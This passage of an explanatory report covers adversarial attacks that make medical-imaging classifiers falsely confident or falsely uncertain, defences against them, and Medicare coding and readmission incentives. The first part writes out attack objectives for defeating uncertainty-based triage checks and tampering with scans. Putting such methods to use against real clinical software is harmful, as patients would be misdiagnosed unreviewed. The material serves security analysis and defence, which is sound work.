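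All of this relies on low uncertainty meaning a low risk of error. An attacker can break that link in either direction.

### Who would alter a scan

The evidence in this case comes from experiments, so the attackers are hypothetical. An extortionist could make the software uncertain about ordinary scans and demand money to stop. The hospital might mistake the growing queue of uncertain scans for a software fault, whereas ransomware is usually obvious because files no longer open. The extortionist could also claim to have altered an unknown number of past scans. The hospital would then have to pay or reread them all, even if the claim was a bluff.

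A saboteur wants the disruption itself. The saboteur might be a dismissed employee who wants revenge, or a competitor who wants the hospital to drop the product. Much of the harm would fall on patients, whose diagnoses would come late.

An insider who wants to hide or invent a finding has a narrower aim. A pilot whose licence depends on a normal heart recording might pay a technician to alter it, and someone suing over an injury might pay for a scan that shows one. (Providers who bill for what the software finds also have a motive, which the next section covers.) The insider may need to change only one file, but the model's prediction must be wrong and confident, or a clinician will look at it.

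Ledda and colleagues describe these two kinds of damage in standard security terms. An overconfidence attack harms the system's integrity, because the hospital accepts readings it should have checked. An underconfidence attack harms its availability, because clinicians get more referrals than they can handle or start ignoring the software.

### Making the software sure

Ledda and colleagues write both attacks as one problem:

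minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it and U is the reported uncertainty. Setting γ to 1 gives the overconfidence attack and −1 the underconfidence attack. The problem doesn't include the correct diagnosis, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

Suppose a network with Monte Carlo dropout analyses a scan five times and gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 that there is no tumour. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.048. The "minimum variance attack" tries to make the five answers agree:

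minimise (average of f_s · f_s) − f̄ · f̄

where f_s lists the class probabilities from run s and f̄ is their average. The weakness of this attack is that five answers of exactly 0.6 would satisfy it perfectly. The variance would be zero, but the entropy would still be 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. A hospital that refers scans by entropy would still send this one to a clinician.

The "stabilizing attack" instead pushes up the average probability of whichever answer the software already favours, which we can call ŷ:

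minimise −log f̄_ŷ(x + δ)

The average can only get close to 1 if nearly all the runs do, so the variance falls too. At an average of 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.06, and the scan passes as tumour-free without anyone looking at it.

This works for an insider who wants to hide a tumour only if the software already leans towards the wrong answer. If it has found the tumour, the attacker must first change the answer. Ledda and colleagues observed that uncertainty rises as the image approaches the border between two answers and falls only on the other side. An attack that stops as soon as the answer flips would therefore leave the scan looking uncertain. Moving the image further past the border takes a larger change, which is easier to notice.

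Ledda and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The targets included networks with dropout and ensembles of five networks. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. At that limit, the variance fell to around one millionth for the ensembles and one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. The stabilizing attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the minimum variance attack did, and neither attack reduced accuracy. The researchers were surprised that the ensembles were the least robust, since ensembles have a good reputation for accuracy. They suggest that using more than five networks might help, though it would require more computation.

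A second test mixed 600 familiar photographs with 900 from categories that the networks had never seen. Without an attack, rejecting the photographs the networks were least certain about mostly removed the unfamiliar ones. As the attack changed the unfamiliar photographs more, the filter eventually rejected familiar ones first. A hospital relies on this filter to flag rare diseases and pictures from new types of scanner, for which the software has the least relevant training data.

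Some medical software outlines a tumour instead of naming a disease, and gives an uncertainty for each pixel. On ordinary photographs, the uncertainty is highest along the edges of objects, where the minimum variance attack did little. Ledda and colleagues therefore tried pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, which removed the uncertainty at the edges too. On a scan, the same attack might make the model label a tumour as background and show no uncertainty about it. But they illustrated the attack with only two photographs, too few to show how often it works.

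### Flooding the reviewers

Ledda and colleagues defined the underconfidence attack in 2023 but left testing it to later work. Arce and colleagues have since tested both overconfidence and underconfidence attacks on a small Bayesian neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They also gave it pictures of the letters A to J to see whether uncertainty could identify unfamiliar images. Without an attack, the network's predictions mostly had low entropy for digits and had high entropy for letters, as they should.

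One attack raised the entropy of the model's predictions on digits by steering them towards equal probabilities for all ten classes. With a perturbation budget of 0.5, it made entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but a budget of 0.5 still nearly removed the gap between the two groups. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of that size evenly over the 784 pixels alters each by less than 2% of the range.

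Raising the uncertainty was much harder in Arce and colleagues' linear regression, probably because the noise there was the same for every input. In a classifier, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty also depends on the image. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 has high entropy even if every network drawn from the posterior gives it the same probabilities, so the attacker only has to move a digit towards the nearest decision boundary. To lower the entropy of a letter, the attacker must get nearly all the networks to agree on one digit.

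The images are tiny grey characters, not medical images, and the network had two hidden layers of ten neurons each. If the pattern does carry over to scans, the saboteur has an easier job than the insider.

An attacker also doesn't need to alter many scans to cause trouble. Suppose software analyses 1,000 scans a day and refers the 200 it is uncertain about to clinicians. At three minutes each, these take ten hours to review. The hospital has twelve hours of clinician time available, enough for 240 scans. If an attacker makes the software uncertain about 80 more scans each day, clinicians receive 280 and fall behind by 40 a day. After six days, a full day's work is waiting, and a patient with an urgent finding may be at the back of the queue.

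The manager might respond by having clinicians read only the 240 most uncertain scans each day. This clears the queue but makes the attack more dangerous. If the 80 altered scans have the highest entropy, they fill 80 of the 240 places, and 40 genuinely doubtful scans go unread. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of those 40 and 0.5% of the scans it was confident about. The attack then raises the number of wrong readings that no clinician reviews from about 4 a day to about 5.6, even though the attacker only wanted to cause delay.

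A hospital that had used a fixed quota from the start would not have seen a queue. With a fixed threshold, the jump from 200 to 280 referrals is at least a warning, but to benefit from it, the hospital has to track the number of referrals and check whether clinicians keep finding nothing unusual in them.

### The claim that Bayesian networks resist attack

For some years researchers argued that Bayesian neural networks would inherently resist such attacks. One argument was that an altered image should lie away from the training data, where epistemic uncertainty is high, so the high uncertainty would reveal the attack. According to Ledda and colleagues, an early test with Monte Carlo dropout detected 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. A later attack that also lowered the variance evaded the same defence 98% of the time, although it needed notably large changes to the images.

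The other argument was that an attacker would have no direction to follow. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image does the most damage. Each network drawn from the posterior has its own gradient, and in theory these gradients cancel out on average as the data grows without limit. Experiments seemed to confirm this, and other papers began to treat the robustness of Bayesian networks as established.

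Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code behind several of these claims and found errors in how it carried out the attacks. Some of the code averaged the gradients of the separate networks, but a proper attack follows the gradient of their averaged prediction. Numerical overflow turned many gradients into zeros. All the code they examined also applied the softmax function twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a 100% prediction into a 23% one, which distorts the gradient that the attack follows.

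Correcting the errors reduced the measured accuracy to near zero. One earlier study had reported 97.0% accuracy on attacked digits for networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that many researchers treat as the gold standard for approximating the posterior. Feng and colleagues measured 2.19%. For a faster approximation, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

They then trained their own networks. The Hamiltonian version classified 0.57% of attacked digits correctly, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, three approximate Bayesian methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, against 4.7% for an ordinary network of the same design. The attacker could change each pixel of a digit by up to 30% of its range, a large change, but Feng and colleagues also found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks with smaller changes.

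Feng and colleagues' detection results are slightly more favourable than their summary suggests. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy on what remained. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random removal 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. Against an attack on both the answer and the uncertainty, the three approximate methods scored between 17% and 27% on digits. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60%, so its uncertainty still helped somewhat to detect altered images. When the attacker instead disguised pictures of clothing as familiar digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47%, slightly worse than chance.

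A better approximation to the posterior may therefore help somewhat. But the Hamiltonian networks had only about 100,000 parameters because the method is too slow for larger ones, so nobody knows how a large one would behave. Feng and colleagues argue that the theory about unlimited data doesn't explain the earlier experimental results, though they don't dispute the theory itself. Arce and colleagues say the matter is still under debate, although the results of their own attacks on the digit network are consistent with Feng's. For now, a hospital has no reason to assume that Bayesian software is safer from attack than other software.

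### Training against the attacks

Adversarial training was designed to protect a network's answers. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* examines whether it also protects the network's uncertainty estimates. For each image, the study measures the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach within the budget, where a small gap means the attacker has little control.

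Across 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one result that the study marks as unreliable. The maximum is 2.30, the highest possible entropy with ten classes. The ranking includes no undefended classifiers, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. A separate test on models that outline objects in images compared an undefended model with an adversarially trained one. The gap was 2.64 for the undefended model and 0.25 for the trained one, out of a maximum of 3.04. An attacker could therefore push the undefended model's uncertainty close to either extreme. However, the two models also had different designs, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

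The study explains part of the effect with a formula for two classes. If the true probability of an answer is z and the attacker can shift the prediction by β, the best adversarially trained model reports

α = z − β(2z − 1)

When z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the model outputs 0.74. The model is less confident than it should be, so an attacker who wants high confidence has to raise the output further.

With this protection, a hospital that refers everything below 80% confidence would send that scan to a clinician even though nobody has tampered with it. Before, it would have let the scan through. One of the 15 classifiers had an average confidence about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. The hospital could lower its threshold to compensate, but that would remove some of the protection, because an attacker would not have to raise the model's confidence as much.

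The training was less reliable for unfamiliar images. The study tested six of the classifiers on new categories that resembled the ones in their training data. Without an attack, an unfamiliar image had the higher entropy in 82% to 84% of comparisons with a familiar one. After the attack, this fell to between 64% and 68% for five of the classifiers and to 35% for the sixth.

The study tested 23 classifiers, none of them Bayesian, and measured only entropy. Feng and colleagues note that earlier attempts to combine adversarial training with Bayesian networks changed the inference so that it was no longer properly Bayesian, and checked only accuracy. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) addresses the flooding problem more directly. Its method creates images that a network classifies correctly but with little confidence, and adds them to the training data.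 The paper reports that this defends well against underconfidence attacks.

### Heart recordings and medical scans

Wiedeman and Wang tested defences on two electrocardiogram datasets, one with single-lead recordings and four classes, and the other with twelve-lead recordings and nine classes. Standard attacks leave square-edged marks that no heart would produce, so the researchers also used a smoothed version that looks natural.

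Their defence is meant to give the networks in an ensemble different weaknesses. It trains the networks so that their internal features correlate as little as possible, and feeds different frequency bands of the signal to different networks. A change that fools one network should then affect the others differently, and their disagreement shows up as uncertainty.

The table shows results for a smoothed attack of medium strength. A "good outcome" is a reading that is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. All figures are percentages, and those for good outcomes are averaged over all thresholds.

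| Ensemble | One lead: accuracy, clean | One lead: accuracy, attacked | One lead: good outcomes, attacked | Twelve leads: accuracy, clean | Twelve leads: accuracy, attacked | Twelve leads: good outcomes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 3.3 | 18.6 | 80.3 | 7.5 | 33.0 |
| Diversified | 85.6 | 3.9 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 66.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 21.8 | 60.0 |

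The diversified ensemble was just as easy to fool as the ordinary one, but its errors came with much more uncertainty. For triage that is a useful way to fail, since a clinician would see most of the wrong readings. Adversarial training kept more of the answers correct, but on the twelve-lead data it cost 22 percentage points of accuracy on clean recordings, too much for most hospitals to accept. (Its twelve-lead figures are identical for the standard and the smoothed attacks, to two decimals, so there may be a copying error in them.)

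Wiedeman and Wang also simulated referral to clinicians who never make mistakes. They left half of the recordings clean, attacked the rest at three strengths, and referred the most uncertain recordings. The diversified ensemble left the fewest errors on the attacked twelve-lead data but did marginally worse than the ordinary ensemble on clean twelve-lead data.

These attacks were designed to change the model's answer, not its uncertainty. An attacker who knew about the referral system would try to make the networks agree on the wrong answer, as the stabilizing attack does. An ensemble whose networks have different weaknesses should make that harder, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

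Most of the evidence on medical scans still concerns wrong answers rather than false certainty or doubt. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports that Ma and colleagues earlier found medical images significantly more vulnerable to attack than ordinary photographs. They suspected that the fine detail in medical images makes small changes more effective, and that networks designed for photographs are larger than medical tasks require. If they are right, experiments on photographs may understate the danger to hospitals.

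*CalCErt* (2026) gives defenders an upper limit on how far a model's confidence on medical images can differ from its accuracy under changes of a given size. Testing against known attacks can't provide such a limit, because a better attack may still succeed. *CalCErt* calculates a separate limit for each band of confidence, which suits triage because a hospital cares most about the band whose scans it lets through unread. The method gave usable limits across 11 classification tasks and 220 combinations of task, network and type of change. The limits apply to groups of scans, so they can't rule out that someone has altered a particular patient's file.

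### Getting at the file

Nearly all of these experiments assume a white-box attacker. *When Background Matters* (2026) instead develops an attack that transfers between models and tests it on systems that answer questions about medical images, including mammograms and pictures of skin. The attack targets the systems' answers, so the paper doesn't show whether an attacker without white-box access could also control their uncertainty. On the wine data, most of Arce and colleagues' gray-box attacks on the whole predictive distribution worked well, though perhaps mainly by moving the forecast.

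The attacker also needs access to the image. Wiedeman and Wang describe malware that intercepts a recording and changes the signal before the software analyses it, without touching the model. Even trained readers may not notice, because the altered recording can look like an unaltered one and the right diagnosis is often debatable.

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that this kind of access was realistic. With a hospital's permission, they hid a small device on the connection to its CT scanner and intercepted scans. They also built software that adds signs of lung cancer to CT scans or removes them. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering accepted most of the altered scans as real, and the changes also fooled a cancer-screening model.

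An insider who can alter a scan well enough to fool a radiologist, as in their attack, gains little from also making the software sure, because there is no need to keep the scan away from radiologists. Lowering the uncertainty is worth the effort mainly when the change would fool the software but not a person. Raising it to flood radiologists with scans doesn't require fooling anybody, but an attacker who can alter hundreds of scans a day could probably also delete them or lock the archive. The main advantage of flooding is that it may go unnoticed for longer.

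Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will find and fix security flaws. In its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the agency lists manipulated inputs and poisoned training data among the threats makers should consider. A maker that tests only whether altered scans change the diagnosis would miss an attack on the referral threshold, so it would also have to measure how many scans an attacker can move across that threshold in each direction.

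A more basic protection, which doesn't depend on the model, is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each image and for the software to check it before the analysis. The software can then detect any change made to the file after signing, however small. This protects against malware on the network, provided the attacker can't get the signing key, but not against a technician who scans the wrong person or alters the image before the scanner signs it.

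## Hospital coding and billing: providers paid according to a prediction

A digital signature that shows nobody changed a scan on its way to the software is no help in detecting wrong diagnoses in a patient's record, because the doctors and clerks who enter them are authorised to do so. In the United States, formulas use those diagnoses to predict how much a patient will cost or how likely the patient is to return to hospital. The predictions affect what hospitals and insurers receive from Medicare, the public insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. A hospital or insurer can therefore raise its income by adding diagnoses to records it lawfully holds. Many of the added diagnoses are true, which makes this practice harder to judge than a forged payslip.

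### Why healthcare invites manipulation

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that healthcare is unusually exposed to adversarial attacks. It begins by noting that Americans spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016 and that one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. It also reports that some doctors billed at the highest allowed rate more than 90% of the time.

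Cheats also have a good chance of escaping, because specialists often disagree about the right diagnosis. They disagree even about well-defined readings, so someone who alters only borderline cases can defend each change. Software would also help most in these borderline cases.

Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to leave more of the checking to software. Insurers already required particular tests as proof before they paid, so requiring an algorithm's confirmation seemed a natural next step. The paper gives an example based on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer had required a neural network to confirm each operation, he could have added invisible noise to his borderline images. In tests on three medical classifiers, such noise cut accuracy to zero with average confidence at about 100%,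 so a confidence threshold would not have sent the images to a human.

The insurer could also be the attacker. If it had to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could alter mildly positive images so that the software missed the disease, and pay for fewer operations.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that upcoding, in which doctors and hospitals choose the billing codes that bring in the most money, is arguably already an attack on the formulas that set payments, and it doesn't require altering an image. Each code may be true on its own even when the combination earns an unusually high payment. A shorter version of the argument, published in *Science* in 2019, gives the example of a claim that is denied when it lists "metabolic syndrome" but approved when it lists conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol.

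Part of the forecast has come true. In 2025 Medicare announced a trial in six states in which private companies use AI, alongside clinicians, to review requests for certain procedures before Medicare agrees to pay. Attacks on medical images have mostly been laboratory experiments. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) repeats the warning about billing fraud, but the later attacks it describes are experiments on eye-disease classifiers. The large sums in recent federal cases come from diagnosis codes, which anyone with access to the record can add without knowing any machine learning.

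### Readmission scores and the protection of small hospitals

Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days. The scheme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates an excess readmission ratio for each condition, which CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* defines as the predicted rate of unplanned readmissions divided by the expected rate. Both rates come from one hierarchical regression:

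log(p/(1 − p)) = α_h + βᵀz, where α_h ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here p is the chance that a patient of hospital h is readmitted, z lists the patient's age and recorded illnesses, and α_h is the hospital's own effect. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, explains that the predicted number of readmissions reflects both the hospital's patients and its effect on them. The expected number is for the same patients at an average hospital, so it uses μ in place of α_h.

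The estimate of α_h shrinks towards μ, more so when the hospital has few patients. The method is called empirical Bayes, and it is Bayesian in a limited sense because CMS estimates μ and τ from all hospitals' data and then treats them as known.

"Predicted" is confusing here because the readmissions have already happened. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, noted in 2018 that one would usually compare a hospital's observed readmissions with the expected number. The penalty formula uses the predicted number instead, so a hospital's score depends on how much weight the model gives to the hospital's own record.

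A simplified example shows how much a hospital's number of patients affects its estimated rate. Suppose the estimate uses the insurers' credibility formula, with a weight of n/(n + 100) on the hospital's own rate, where n is its number of patients, and the remaining weight on the national rate. Two hospitals both have a readmission rate of 20%, against 15% nationally. For the hospital with 50 patients, the weight is one third and the estimated rate is 16.7%. For the one with 900 patients, the weight is 90% and the estimated rate is 19.5%. If both have average patients, their ratios are 1.11 and 1.30.

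Two hospitals with the same observed rate can reasonably be treated differently if one is much larger. If the true rate is 15%, a hospital with 50 patients would reach 20% or more about one time in five by luck alone. For a hospital with 900 patients, 20% is more than four standard deviations above 15%, so luck is a very poor explanation.

The protection still costs Medicare money, because bad small hospitals escape most of their penalties and the scheme has no bonuses for good small hospitals to lose in return. Small hospitals may also be worse on average. In an earlier Medicare model of deaths after heart attacks, shrinkage towards the national average made hospitals with few such patients look much safer than they were. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a report by statisticians for CMS, recommended considering other targets for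 the shrinkage, such as the average of hospitals with a similar number of patients. If small hospitals in the example averaged 17%, the estimate for the one with 50 patients would be 18% instead of 16.7%.

Few hospitals would turn patients away to look small, since that would usually cost more than the penalty, but a hospital can change its expected rate for less.

### What extra diagnoses do to the score

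Suppose the two hospitals start to record their patients' other illnesses more fully, and the expected rate for those patients rises from 15% to 17%. In the simplified version, the predicted rate is

expected rate + weight × (own rate − expected rate)

For the large hospital this gives 17 + 0.9 × 3, or 19.7%. Its ratio falls from 1.30 to 1.16, although exactly the same patients came back. The small hospital's ratio falls from 1.11 to 1.06. If Medicare pays the large hospital $7.2 million for these patients and takes back roughly the excess share, the new diagnoses save the hospital about $1 million. (The actual penalty formula has further adjustments, and the penalty can't exceed 3% of a hospital's base payments.)

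Adding diagnoses helps a hospital only if it adds more than other hospitals do. CMS re-estimates the regression from all hospitals' records, so if every hospital adds the same diagnoses, each diagnosis comes to predict fewer readmissions and the average ratio stays close to 1. A hospital that doesn't change its coding while others add diagnoses looks worse each year, even if its care stays the same.

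When a researcher applies one fixed formula to several years of data, the expected readmission rate rises as recorded illness rises. The risk-adjusted rate then appears to fall even if the same share of patients return.

### How much of the fall in readmissions was real

Official and academic reports credited the penalties with a large fall in readmissions. In a 2018 research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Ibrahim and colleagues used Medicare claims to estimate that about 63% of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the penalised conditions came from patients being recorded as sicker.

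Ody and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2019, traced much of the same effect to a change in electronic claims rather than to gaming by hospitals. Around the time the scheme started, a new claims standard let hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses instead of about ten, so patients with many illnesses had more of them recorded. Accounting for the new standard reduced the measured fall in readmissions for the penalised conditions by 48%.

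Ody and colleagues then questioned the comparison behind the rest of the fall in readmissions. Earlier studies had compared the penalised conditions with groups of patients whose readmission rates were lower to begin with, and a high rate has more room to fall. After adjusting for this too, they could not distinguish the fall for penalised conditions from the fall in two comparison groups. They concluded that the penalties either had no effect or reduced readmissions by about the same amount everywhere, including where no penalty applied.

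Coding can't explain all of the fall in readmission rates, because the rates fell even before they were adjusted for patients' illness. MedPAC's 2018 report to Congress therefore credited the penalties with part of the fall. Some of the rise in recorded illness may also have been real, because hospitals were treating more of the milder cases without admitting them, so the patients they did admit were sicker on average.

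The longer lists were not necessarily less accurate. If a patient had fifteen illnesses and the old form had room for only ten, the old expected rate was too low and the new one is closer to the truth. Neither study shows how many hospitals added diagnoses to avoid penalties. But they show that a score can improve a lot without any change in patients' care, and that an honest change to a form was enough to cause much of the improvement.

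### Medicare Advantage, where the forecast sets the price

Medicare Advantage involves far more money than readmission penalties do. Under the program, private insurers cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare. CMS pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that predicts the member's costs from age, sex and diagnoses. The score comes from an ordinary regression, not a Bayesian model.

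In simplified form,

payment = base amount × (demographic score + sum of the scores for each recorded condition)

Suppose the base is $12,000 a year and a chronic illness has a score of 0.3. Recording the illness for a member adds $3,600 to the next year's payment. The law requires CMS to reduce all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9% to offset heavier coding, which leaves about $3,400. An insurer that adds this diagnosis to 500 members' records receives about $1.7 million more. If the illness is mild, already cured or invented, the members' care costs hardly any more.

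The insurer has no reason to manipulate the prediction's uncertainty, because CMS pays the predicted amount however uncertain it is. The weakness is in the score of 0.3, which comes from a model that CMS fits to patients in traditional Medicare, as KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* explains. Doctors there usually receive a fee for each service and have less reason to list every illness, so a recorded diagnosis tends to mean that the illness needed attention. Insurers that search old records for the same diagnosis find milder cases, but CMS pays as if those patients cost as much as the ones in traditional Medicare.

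MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on these members in 2026 than it would if they were in traditional Medicare. Heavier coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Another $57 billion comes from favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their scores predict join these plans more often. These figures add up to slightly more than the total because, without the two effects, Medicare would spend about $3 billion less on these members than in traditional Medicare. Selection requires no change to anyone's record, so it would be wrong to attribute the full $76 billion to upcoding.

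MedPAC projects that risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after the 5.9% reduction. Insurers dispute this. Buck (2026), in a memo titled *MedPAC* from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5% to 2%. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* defends MedPAC's estimates against what it describes as an advocacy campaign. If the 1.5% to 2% difference is what remains after the 5.9% reduction, coding would still cost roughly $10 billion a year. WUSF's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) reports a similar estimate of $9 billion to $12 billion a year over the previous decade, from a study co-written by Keith Joiner of the University of Arizona.

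Taxpayers bear most of the excess. Everyone in Medicare, including people in traditional Medicare, also pays part of it through premiums. MedPAC expects the full $76 billion to raise premiums by about $175 per person in 2026. Members of the private plans get some of the money back as extra benefits, such as help with glasses or hearing aids, so the patients whose records contain the added diagnoses have little reason to complain.

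### Two settlements

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, a large group of insurers and medical practices, agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses they had submitted between 2009 and 2018. According to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged the following procedure:

1. Kaiser searched patients' medical histories for diagnoses that it had not yet sent to CMS.
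2. It sent its doctors "queries" that urged them to add these diagnoses to the record of a past visit.
3. The doctors added them in notes called addenda, often months after the visit and sometimes more than a year later. Many of the diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit.
4. Kaiser set targets for doctors and clinics, and linked bonuses to meeting them.

The government also alleged that Kaiser ignored warnings from its own doctors and auditors. Two former employees had sued as whistleblowers, and their share of the settlement is $95 million. No court has decided whether Kaiser broke the law. The Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026) quotes Kaiser's statement that the agreement contains no admission of wrongdoing.

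The other case began with the provider's own disclosure. The Villages Health, a medical group in a Florida retirement community, agreed in August 2026 to a $541.5 million settlement over diagnoses from 2020 to 2024. Mondaq's *The Villages Health System Settles Medicare Advantage Risk-Adjustment Allegations For $541.5 Million* reports that outside consultants told the group in 2016 and 2019 that it was "undercoding". Its staff then proposed extra diagnoses for old records, and sometimes wrote in monitoring or treatment to support them. A doctor had to approve each change. In "sprints", staff picked one profitable condition and sent proposals to doctors who had already been willing to record it.

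The group audited itself in 2024, stopped both practices and reported them to the government. Its own coders found no support for about 54% of the high-risk diagnoses they checked from 2023. An outside consultant who reviewed the retrospective coding for that year found no support for 23%. The two reviews covered different samples, so they don't contradict each other. Many of the diagnoses they checked were valid, even though the case led to one of the year's largest settlements.

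The Villages Health estimated that the unsupported diagnoses had brought it $361 million, and the settlement is one and a half times that sum. The government may not collect all of it because the group filed for bankruptcy in 2025, leaving the government with a claim on the remaining estate. That claim shrinks as insurers return money for the same diagnoses.

### Fraud, allegations and generous coding

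These cases differ in how much has been proved. The Florida dermatologist's case went through a criminal court, but his crime was performing unnecessary surgery, not manipulating a risk score. Kaiser settled allegations that it has not admitted. The Villages Health falls between them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Villages Health System LLC Agrees to $541.5M Settlement* (2026) describes its case as "self-disclosed allegations", so the group reported the problem itself, but a settlement is not a court finding.

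Much heavy coding is legal. CMS accepts a diagnosis if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it and, for outpatients, if it required or affected care at that visit. A doctor who notices untreated depression at a yearly check-up, treats it and records it has followed the rules, and the insurer's payment rises as it should. Traditional Medicare may also record too few diagnoses. MedPAC lists both thorough documentation and fraudulent submissions among the causes of the coding gap and says it often can't separate them with the available data. Its $22 billion figure is therefore an estimate of excess payment, and nobody knows what share of it is fraud.

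Some programmes may mislead even when every diagnosis they add is correct. National Law Review's *Four Is A Trend* describes a national insurer that agreed in 2026 to pay $117.7 million over a review of patients' charts. The government alleged that the insurer added diagnoses it judged the charts to support but didn't remove those they didn't support. Suppose a review finds 60 missing diagnoses and 50 false ones. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the total by ten, while adding only the missing ones would raise it by 60. An auditor who checked only the new diagnoses would find no errors.

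### Changing the formula

The 5.9% reduction is the same for every insurer, however it codes. An insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does is paid 5.9% less than the model predicts its members will cost, while one whose scores are 20% higher than they would be under traditional Medicare coding is still paid about 13% too much. MedPAC found eight insurers whose coding in 2024 was more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of members were in plans that coded too little to make up for the reduction. A flat reduction therefore gives every insurer a reason to code more, because heavier coders can spend the extra money on benefits that attract more members.

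Changing which diagnoses count addresses the problem more directly. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the model that, among other changes, dropped conditions that insurers recorded far more often than traditional Medicare did. MedPAC estimates that the new version reduced the coding gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. Björkegren and colleagues tested a similar approach in Nairobi, using rules that gave less weight to behaviour that people could easily change.

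Insurers can adapt to such changes too. They can add extra diagnoses through "unlinked" chart reviews, in which they submit a diagnosis from a patient's record without tying it to a particular visit. Brookings (2026), commenting on CMS's payment plans for 2027, cites estimates that these reviews raised average risk scores by 1.8% as of 2021. CMS proposed to stop counting them, and in estimating the savings it seemed to assume that insurers would recover only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses in other ways. But if a doctor mentioned the illness at any visit that year, the insurer may be able to resubmit the diagnosis linked to that visit.

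CMS also planned to update the model with more recent data on treatment and costs. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* reports that CMS delayed this update to give insurers more time to adjust to the previous change, and that the delay was the main reason the final payment rates were higher than those first proposed.

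## Drug-safety alarms: false reports against a Bayesian filter

Patients, doctors and lawyers can report to the FDA that a medicine harmed someone, and they don't need access to medical records to do so. Manufacturers must by law pass on the reports they receive. The FDA says it has processed about six million reports a year on all the products it regulates. Its staff can't investigate every possible link between a product and an illness, so it uses Bayesian software to pick out suspicious ones. An alarm can lead to a label warning or a recall, so some people would gain from setting one off and others from preventing one.

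### From a count of reports to an alarm

The database doesn't record how many people took a drug, so it can't show what share of them fell ill. The software instead checks whether an illness appears in reports about one drug more often than in reports generally. The expected number of reports for a drug and an illness is

E = (reports naming the drug × reports naming the illness) / all reports

If 200 out of a million reports name a certain drug and 10,000 name liver failure, the number expected to name both by chance, E, is 2. The reporting ratio is the actual number of reports that name both, divided by E.

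This ratio is unreliable for rare combinations. A single report gives a ratio of 10,000 if E is 0.0001, and most of the millions of possible combinations have one report or none. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), the statistician William DuMouchel proposed a remedy now known as the gamma-Poisson shrinker. It treats the number of reports as a Poisson variable with mean λE, where λ is the true reporting ratio, and gives λ a gamma prior. When there is little data, the estimate shrinks towards the average, as with hospital readmission scores. In a white paper on its data mining, the FDA shows a ratio of 10,000 based on one report shrinking to nearly 1.

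In a simplified version, the gamma prior has shape 1 and rate 1, which is like having already seen one report when one was expected. After n reports when E were expected, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 1 + n and rate 1 + E, so its mean is (1 + n)/(1 + E).

A common alarm rule uses EB05, the value that λ exceeds with 95% probability according to the model, rather than the mean. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, for example, counts a signal when EB05 is above 2. This means that, according to the model, there is at least a 95% probability that the illness appears in reports on the drug more than twice as often as expected. With so many combinations to screen, a rule based on the mean would produce far more false alarms.

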